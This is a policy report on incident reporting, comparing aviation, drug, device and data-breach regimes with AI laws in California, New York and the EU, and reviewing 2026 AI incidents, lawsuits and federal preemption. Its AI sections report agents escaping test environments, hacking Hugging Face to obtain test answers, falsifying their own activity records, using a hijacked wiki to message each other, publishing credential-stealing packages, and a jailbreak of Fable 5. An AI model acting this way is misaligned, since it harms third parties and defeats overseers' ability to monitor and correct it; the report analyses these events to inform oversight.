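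A safe harbour might persuade more people to report incidents. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not demand the report as evidence. But this protection might leave an injured patient with less evidence for a lawsuit. A narrower safe harbour would protect only the report, so courts could still use the company's ordinary records.

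### Drugs and medical devices

Under-reporting is especially severe for drug reactions. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported with the number that occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported. Even very serious reactions often go unreported. Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

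These figures mostly measure whether doctors and other health workers report what they see, so they do not show how well drug companies meet their own legal duties.

Medical devices provide a better test of compulsory reporting by companies, because manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in the main US device database, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. They normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million reports that arrived between September 2019 and December 2022:

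| Time taken to report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | About 15.5% |

The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Three manufacturers filed more than half of all late reports, so a regulator could reduce late reporting considerably by pursuing a few companies. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the lowest-risk devices.

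The study couldn't count reports that manufacturers never sent, or show how much harm the delays caused. Many problems may never reach the manufacturer. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, about 45% of health workers had come across a harm involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The two averages come from different sets of surveys, and the results varied widely.

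### Data breaches and the evidence on cause

All fifty US states require companies to disclose certain thefts of personal data. The states adopted these laws at different times and with different terms, so researchers can look for an effect on crime. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used synthetic control, which compares a state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its record before the law.

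Wei and Heim report that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to notify the state attorney general, possibly because the companies became more careful. Some laws had exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report a theft even when the thief had also taken the key. Wei and Heim report that complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

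This is better evidence of cause and effect than the aviation record. It also suggests that the wording of a law and who receives the reports matter a great deal. But the finding is disputed. Other researchers compared states before and after such laws and found no fall in breaches or the misuse of stolen data. Kesari's measure is also incomplete, because it counts complaints and consumers do not report every identity theft.

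Cybersecurity also shows the problems with adding reporting duties one at a time. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies and sometimes overlapping. Having so many separate requirements makes the data harder to combine and gives companies more forms to fill in.

### Why counts mislead

A rising number of reports can be good news. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes how NASA welcomed the surge of reports it received in 2023. Conversely, when reports to a charter-flight safety programme dropped in 2025, its operators warned that staff might simply be taking part less (AIN, 2025).

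Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a count of AI incidents mixes together:

number of reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use an AI system 10 million times in a year. It causes 20 harms per million uses, or 200 in total, and people report 10% of them. The regulator receives 20 reports. The next year it receives 40, which could happen in at least three ways:

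| What changed | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Actual harms | Reports | Reports per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system became more dangerous | 10 million | 40 | 10% | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| People reported more | 10 million | 20 | 20% | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| More people used it | 20 million | 20 | 10% | 400 | 40 | 2 |

Dividing reports by the amount of use, the denominator, shows that the system in the last row is no more dangerous per use than before. If use tripled, reports could double even though each use became a third safer. Dividing by use cannot distinguish the first two rows, though. To do that, the regulator needs a separate estimate of how many harms go unreported, such as the one from the inspectors' sample of hospital patients.

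Reports of serious drug reactions in the United States rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, about four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Greater use therefore cannot explain most of the rise, which could be due to more dangerous drugs or better reporting.

For AI, both the harms and the amount of use are often uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that those entries covered two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because a few of the 2025 entries described large numbers of people. The sixfold rise in entries is therefore very weak evidence of how the danger changed.

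The method estimates trends in harm and use separately. It classifies a problem as escalating if both use and harm per use are rising, and as mitigating if use is rising but harm per use is falling, since safeguards may be working. It gives no estimate when the evidence cannot narrow one to within a factor of 100. Withholding an estimate in such cases is a sensible rule for a government facing ambiguous evidence, though officials under pressure to explain an alarming graph may find it hard to follow.

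### Is incident reporting low-regret?

An incident report can take very little time to write. PolicyRisk's *Pilots' safety whispers get NASA form refresh* gives NASA's estimate that its aviation and railway reporting systems receive 100,000 reports a year, each taking about half an hour, for a total of 50,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that time costs $5 million a year, excluding NASA's staff. US agencies value preventing a death at $10 million, so the reports would justify the cost of writing them if they prevented one death every two years. A report on a complicated AI failure would take much longer, but the developer would often have to investigate the failure anyway.

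Large numbers of reports are more of a problem for the people who receive them. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million US device reports from 2015 to 2019, and manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of cases. Too many warnings can also make people less alert. An estimated 81% to 87% of air traffic controllers' collision alerts are nuisance alerts, and the safety board warned that such high rates may lead controllers to respond poorly to critical ones. A government can reduce this danger by requiring reports only for serious incidents and keeping near-miss reports voluntary, as long as it pays for enough analysts.

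A stronger objection is that legal exposure could leave everyone less informed than if there were no reporting duty. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that incident reports will be used against them in court. For example, an AI developer might stop logging what its agents do unless the law also made documentation compulsory, as Casper and colleagues propose. A safe harbour for prompt reports would reduce this fear, but one that was too generous could let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting its failures.

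If the risk of catastrophe proves small, an incident reporting system could still be worth having if it also covers everyday harms such as fraud and medical errors. A system limited to catastrophes, as most of the reporting duties US states have placed on frontier developers are, would receive few reports and be low-regret at best. If the risk proves grave, reporting will help only if smaller incidents come before a catastrophe and someone acts on the reports. Supporters of a moratorium doubt that smaller incidents will come first.

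If the evidence stays unclear, incident counts alone may worsen the dispute, since one side can cite the rising total and the other can attribute it to growing use. Developers know roughly how much people use their models, so requiring them to report usage along with incidents would add little to the cost.

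## What AI incident reporting laws caught and missed in 2026

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly left their test environments and interfered with other organisations' computers. California and the European Union already required developers to report some kinds of incident, but on the whole these requirements did not give governments early warning. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, the public learned of these events from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies themselves and companies that the agents had broken into.

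### Triggers and deadlines

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | In force during 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, from January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition | 72 hours | No, it starts in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Yes, with fines possible from August |
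| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants | 15 days at most | No |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives the Californian deadlines in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The EU's Code of Practice sets more exact deadlines for Article 55. Companies that have signed the code, including OpenAI, have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but the EU has since postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest.

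The definitions turned out to matter more than the deadlines. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage
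- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois copied this definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. In all three states, therefore, three of the four categories require someone to have been harmed.

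### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents falsified the records of their own activity.

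Hugging Face itself detected the attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. California officials said the attack fell below the threshold for a compulsory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deception could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The falsified records make it easier to argue that they had. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is harder to argue because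 an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than a disaster that kills 50 people.

A wider definition might not have brought the news much sooner. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If it recognised its own agents on 16 July, when Hugging Face made the attack public, the reporting deadline would have been 19 July under New York's rule, 21 July under the EU code's five-day limit and 31 July under California's 15-day rule.

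A Californian report would not have contained much either, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would have needed to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what the agents' instructions rewarded, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before.

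### Earlier incidents that surfaced later

Something similar had happened before, more than once.

| Incident | When it happened | How others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki, made about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another | Spring, for two months | Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details | May | It came to light after the attack on Hugging Face |
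| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal | June | The Australian government heard about it in September |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website after a practice form failed to load | May and August | Anthropic told the government and announced it in October |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

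The date Australia learned of the breach comes from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes the two Anthropic cases.

EU officials heard about only some of this. OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, but the European Commission would not say when it received the report. According to LawAI, OpenAI apparently did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Australian one.

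The delays had at least two causes, slow disclosure and slow detection. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly, so a strict deadline could have helped. Anthropic took around two months to notice the false police tip, then told the police fairly quickly. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have made little difference in that case.

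The RubyGems case is probably the most important omission. It happened about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and it also involved OpenAI's agents interfering with a service that software developers rely on. A regulator who knew about it in May could have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents. The case was the same kind of warning as the near miss before the 1974 TWA crash.

It is less certain that a report would have prevented the July attack. OpenAI would first have had to realise what its agents were doing, and Newsom's administration has since said that some agents hacked other companies undetected for months. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, would also have needed the power to demand an investigation, and LawAI finds nothing in the law that provides it.

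### Why the laws missed them

The requirement for harm explains most of the gap in California. Such a requirement might make sense in a law that imposed a heavy penalty, but a report takes little effort and helps find out whether a problem is serious. Under the deception category, a developer has to report an incident only if it already knows that the incident shows a higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to help determine whether the risk is higher.

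Other American laws have similar gaps. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes rules that require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they decide it is material to investors, as well as state laws on stolen personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell anyone if the behaviour doesn't affect investors or consumers or expose personal data.

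The EU's definition of a serious incident fits general-purpose models poorly because it was written when the AI Act covered only AI systems, meaning complete set-ups that people can use for some purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT but kept the old definition. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and lawyers usually take "property" here to mean physical objects.

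The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) covers Article 73 and not the duty for models, but separate Commission guidelines and the Code of Practice both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. One of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. LawAI finds this reading compelling. It is also the sensible one, since a duty that covered the theft of a model but not theft by a model would leave out much of the danger. But neither document binds the courts, so a company could still argue for the narrower definition.

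It is also unclear whether the AI Act requires companies to report incidents involving unreleased models. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market and ties its reporting duty for models to market access. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one it did not intend to release. It publicly released another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident under the Act, and that a proper report must then cover the internal model too.

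If so, the EU's right to be told about the attack depended partly on OpenAI's release schedule. The same attack by internal models alone might not have been reportable. That is a poor basis for a warning system, because companies often keep their strongest models internal.

SB 53 covers internal models, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Public information doesn't show whether the internal model in the July attack exceeded that threshold. As developers learn to build capable models with less computing power, more of these models will fall below it.

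All these laws also rely on the developer to notice the incident. Outside researchers found the German wiki, although OpenAI had far better access to its own agents. LawAI therefore wants the law to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that requirement, a company could avoid reporting by monitoring its agents less closely.

### What California and others propose

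Governor Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law on four subjects: independent verifiers based inside developers' offices, independent checks of developers' safety documents, a tested "kill switch" for frontier models, and a definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control. It also brought forward the deadline for writing the criteria for independent verifiers to 1 May 2027. Kuang (2026) observes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

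The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations on 18 November. Besides widening incident reporting, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and gain the authority to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of this is law yet, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

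GovAI's recommendations are mostly about how to learn from incidents. It wants governments to:

1. make developers report near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to trace an agent to the company that runs it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours for early and candid reports
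7. require plans to fix the failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The fourth would have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know which company to call.

LawAI's first priority is a new definition for SB 53 that would require developers to report certain events whether or not harm followed. These include unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model evading its controls, a model attacking computer systems on its own, and any damage or disruption to critical infrastructure. People can observe most of these events. It is much easier for an engineer to establish that an agent reached the internet without permission than to determine whether this "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

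Under LawAI's proposal, the Office of Emergency Services could also add incident categories without a new law, and the reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size. Developers would report near misses and anything else they considered important for public safety. The office could compel testimony, examine the systems involved and send confidential warnings to other developers with the same weakness. At present it may share incident reports with other parts of government but not with other developers.

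OpenAI has asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or obtaining confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. Monitoring would help detect incidents, which a reporting deadline cannot do. But it mostly informs the developer itself, so it can complement a wider reporting duty but not replace it.

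### The federal steps in October

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. A month earlier, Merken and Scarcella had found no federal law that generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, so it is unclear what rule a company would break by refusing to comply.

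Three federal agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) also published voluntary practices. Their definitions fit the events of 2026 better than California's do. A "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

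The practices exclude cases in which an attacker's instructions are the main cause of the agent's behaviour. A model can cause the same damage whether someone tricks it into misbehaving or it crosses a boundary unprompted, but the remedies are different. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, though they were not a hack in the usual sense.

The agencies also advise companies to keep logs that an agent cannot alter, to reconstruct what happened, to find the underlying cause and to strengthen controls before restarting. These steps would answer many of the questions left open in July. But the advice is voluntary, so the careless companies that regulators most need to hear from can ignore it.

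### Will California's lawsuit discourage candour?

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, claiming that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026). Bonta wants civil penalties and an order to change the company's practices. Both claims rely on general laws that predate SB 53.

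The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents" it knows about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

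The number of incidents is also unclear. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Bot Mutiny reports that Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents involving loss of control, but does not list them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge.

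OpenAI complained that it had been singled out. It had published an account of the attack when California said no report was necessary, and it then became the defendant. Hoefer warns that a candid report, which explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Other developers' lawyers will probably advise them to publish less.

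But companies also have to consider what happens if they stay silent and someone else finds out. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company D, that hiding it costs H if it comes out, and that the chance of this is q. Disclosure is the cheaper choice when

q > D/H

With invented values of 20 for D and 50 for H, the company discloses if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40%. If lawsuits raise D to 30 but not H, the threshold rises to 60%, and more incidents stay hidden. If courts also punish concealment, so that H rises to 100, the threshold falls to 30%, and disclosure becomes more attractive than before the lawsuits.

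The effect of the lawsuit therefore depends on what OpenAI has to pay for. A large penalty for the attack itself, with no credit for having disclosed it, would give other companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents that outsiders are unlikely to trace, while a penalty based mainly on withholding information from investigators would give them a reason to disclose. The attack on Hugging Face is also unusual because the victim had already gone to law enforcement and OpenAI had little hope of keeping its role secret. The threat of a lawsuit is more likely to change how companies handle incidents like the RubyGems packages, which other people saw without knowing who was responsible.

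A narrow safe harbour that protects only the report itself would reduce the conflict. The EU already offers part of this protection, since under its Code of Practice a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could also promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. This would be a small concession in return for much better information.

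### What wider duties would be worth

The paperwork would be cheap. If a developer had 80 incidents a year, and each report took an engineer 40 hours at $200 an hour, the reports would cost $640,000. Full investigations might cost ten times as much, or $6.4 million, which a company with revenue above $500 million could afford. A careful company should do most of that work anyway.

Such reports would still be useful if the risk of catastrophe proved small. People who download software need to know about packages that steal login details, and a government needs to know that someone has breached its health portal. A duty to report these events would therefore be close to a no-regret measure.

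If the risk proves grave, reports of near misses and of incidents during internal use could give regulators the warning they lacked between May and July. Current definitions tend to exclude these events because they usually harm nobody or involve models that are not on the market. A duty to report only serious harm from released products would mostly give governments information already available in the news.

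Reports could also help if the evidence stays unclear. People still disagree about whether the July attack showed that a company neglected basic security or that a model is inherently hard to control. Bonta firmly takes the first view in his complaint. Details of the test environment and the agents' instructions would help settle this, particularly if investigators could compare incidents at different companies.

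The main danger is that state offices will receive too many reports. A company that runs very large numbers of agents may see them exceed their permissions every day, usually in trivial ways, and a state office could not read a report on each incident. The federal definition limits the number of reports by covering only "significant" actions, but this gives companies some room to leave things out. LawAI's list of observable events is harder to evade, and companies could report minor incidents in a periodic summary.

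*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that at the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for disclosing more than American law required. But OpenAI described the RubyGems and Australian incidents publicly, if at all, only after Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents, and nobody outside these companies can tell how many similar events remain undisclosed.

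## Whether modest measures keep later choices open

Requiring companies to report more incidents would cost them little, but people on both sides of the AI debate distrust even cheap measures because of what might follow. Supporters of strict limits fear a modest law will satisfy the public and end the pressure for anything stronger, while opponents of regulation fear it will lead to many more laws.

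### Three hypotheses

- Modest rules become a base for better ones. Legislators should then amend them as officials learn more, tightening some duties and dropping others.
- Modest rules take the place of stronger ones, an effect called crowding-out. Public concern and legislative effort should then fall once a modest law passes, even if the evidence of danger grows.
- Modest rules grow into overregulation. Duties should then accumulate whatever the evidence shows, and officials should rarely remove one.

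An invented example shows why the difference matters. A strict law is worth 100 if the risk is grave, but does 40 of harm if it is small. A modest reporting law is worth 10 by itself if the risk is grave and wastes 2 if it is small. It may also change the chance that the strict law passes later:

total value = value by itself + change in the chance of the strict law × value of the strict law

| Effect on the chance of a strict law | Total if risk is grave | Total if risk is small |
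|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | −2 |
| Falls by 20 points | −10 | +6 |
| Rises by 20 points | +30 | −10 |
| Rises by 20 points if risk is grave, falls by 20 if it is small | +30 | +6 |

Crowding-out does harm only if the risk is grave, and escalation does harm only if the risk is small. In the last row, the modest reporting law is a no-regret measure because it makes the later decision depend more on the evidence. If the evidence stays unclear, the law can't do this, and politics determines which way it pushes later policy.

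### Do small steps reduce support for large ones?

Most of the relevant research concerns climate policy. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one with people involved in policymaking. Participants supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a cheap "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of a painless solution. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Politicians who promote a transparency law as a solution to AI risk may therefore weaken support for later action, though they may avoid this by admitting the law's limits.

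In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, Pahle and colleagues (2018) argue the opposite, that early policies can make stricter ones easier to adopt by removing obstacles such as high costs and organised opposition. They use Germany and California as examples.

The two findings are compatible, because the experiments measured survey answers and the case studies followed governments for years. But climate policy did become stricter in Germany and California, so those cases can't show how often early steps aren't followed by stricter ones. Neither study covered AI policy.

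California's experience with AI fits fairly well with the idea that a modest law can be a base for stronger ones. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the state weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. If the weaker law had replaced a stronger one, interest in regulation should have faded, but Governor Newsom's order of September 2026 led to proposals that go well beyond SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. Having a law made its gaps easy to identify, but the attack on Hugging Face would probably have led to demands for regulation even without SB 53.

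Opponents can read the same events as escalation, since SB 53 had been in force for less than a year when the state proposed a power to shut models down. But that proposal followed serious incidents, and other rules have become looser. New York narrowed its RAISE Act before it took effect, the European Union postponed its reporting duty for high-risk systems, and President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI. These cases count against the idea that AI rules only grow.

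### Federal preemption of state laws

A modest federal law can also replace stronger state laws if Congress writes it to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In the summer of 2025, a provision in a budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed specifically at AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If the provision had passed in that form, California, New York and Illinois could not have enforced their frontier AI laws until 2035.

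The moratorium offered almost no federal rules in exchange. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the moratorium or passed federal rules soon. They know of no earlier case in which Congress blocked nearly all state regulation of a new technology before deciding how to regulate it federally. They accept that one set of national rules is better in principle than fifty state ones, but they want Congress to choose its policy before it blocks state rules, even if that policy is deregulation, as it was for airlines in 1978.

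Even after the vote, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that November, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Congress left it out. The administration followed with an executive order against state AI laws in December and recommendations to Congress for a national approach in March, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states kept their AI laws.

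The proposals of 2026 offered more in return. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* summarises its federal duties. A draft from Senate negotiators followed in September, and Stan (2026) describes it in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

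| Proposal | What states would lose | What the federal government would add |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Power to enforce almost all AI-specific laws for ten years | Almost nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft | Power over the development of models for three years | Transparency duties, independent audits and security testing |
| Senate draft | AI laws that the federal law overrides | A duty of care for AI companies and power to block unsafe models |

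LawAI thinks Congress should reject the House draft as written but says a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". It matters most whether a modest federal law sets a floor that states can add to or a ceiling that prevents stronger state laws for as long as it lasts.

In three years, models' hacking ability would grow about 23-fold at the rate the UK's AI Security Institute first estimated, and about 200-fold at the rate it estimated later.

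Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September there was almost no chance of passing a federal law before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Londono notes that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. A compromise might combine modest federal duties with some preemption, so the question of whether federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling for state law is likely to come up again.

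### Definitions that go out of date

A legislature can also limit its later choices by adopting a definition that is hard to update. SB 1047's cost threshold would have been out of date within months, as DeepSeek's much cheaper model showed. DeepSeek's reported cost is not directly comparable to the threshold, because it excludes earlier research and the later training that produced its reasoning model. Still, a law meant for the most capable models would probably have missed one of them. According to Winter and Bullock, earlier versions of the bill had a definition that a regulator could update more easily.

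The EU AI Act gives the European AI Office wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but it mistakenly fixes the focus on models rather than, for example, the companies that make them. If a business modifies another developer's model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with its own legal duties. Officials can raise or lower a threshold, but making the law cover companies instead would require new legislation.

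### How delay closes options

Waiting can also remove choices, most obviously when developers publish model weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, though export controls can still work if applied at the right points. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A government that waits may therefore be unable to recall existing copies and struggle to restrict new ones.

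The longer people and businesses build their work around a model, the more disruptive it is for a government to restrict or withdraw it, even where the law still allows this. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Growing companies also gain political influence, as the weakening of SB 53 suggests. But they don't always use it against regulation. By late June, having just seen what the government could do without clear rules, some in the industry wanted a return to rules like President Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

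### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls of 12 June applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and led the company to suspend its two newest models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had told the company about a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile users could exploit such a method.

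Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

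The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

The episode is imperfect evidence of how an unprepared government behaves, because officials were already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy expert Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether the order was meant to punish the company or protect national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

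The government had technical help, since it had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But there was no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify action. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials had needed answers to these questions before acting, they might have tested older models before the withdrawal instead of afterwards.

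### Did this amount to licensing?

Conner, writing for Lawfare in October 2026, called the outcome a "de facto" licensing system. He had argued in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress that no single step created a licence, but the government had come to decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it.

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which supports this view because it suggests Anthropic was not simply a target. Lee (2026) drew the same conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Foundation for American Innovation added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

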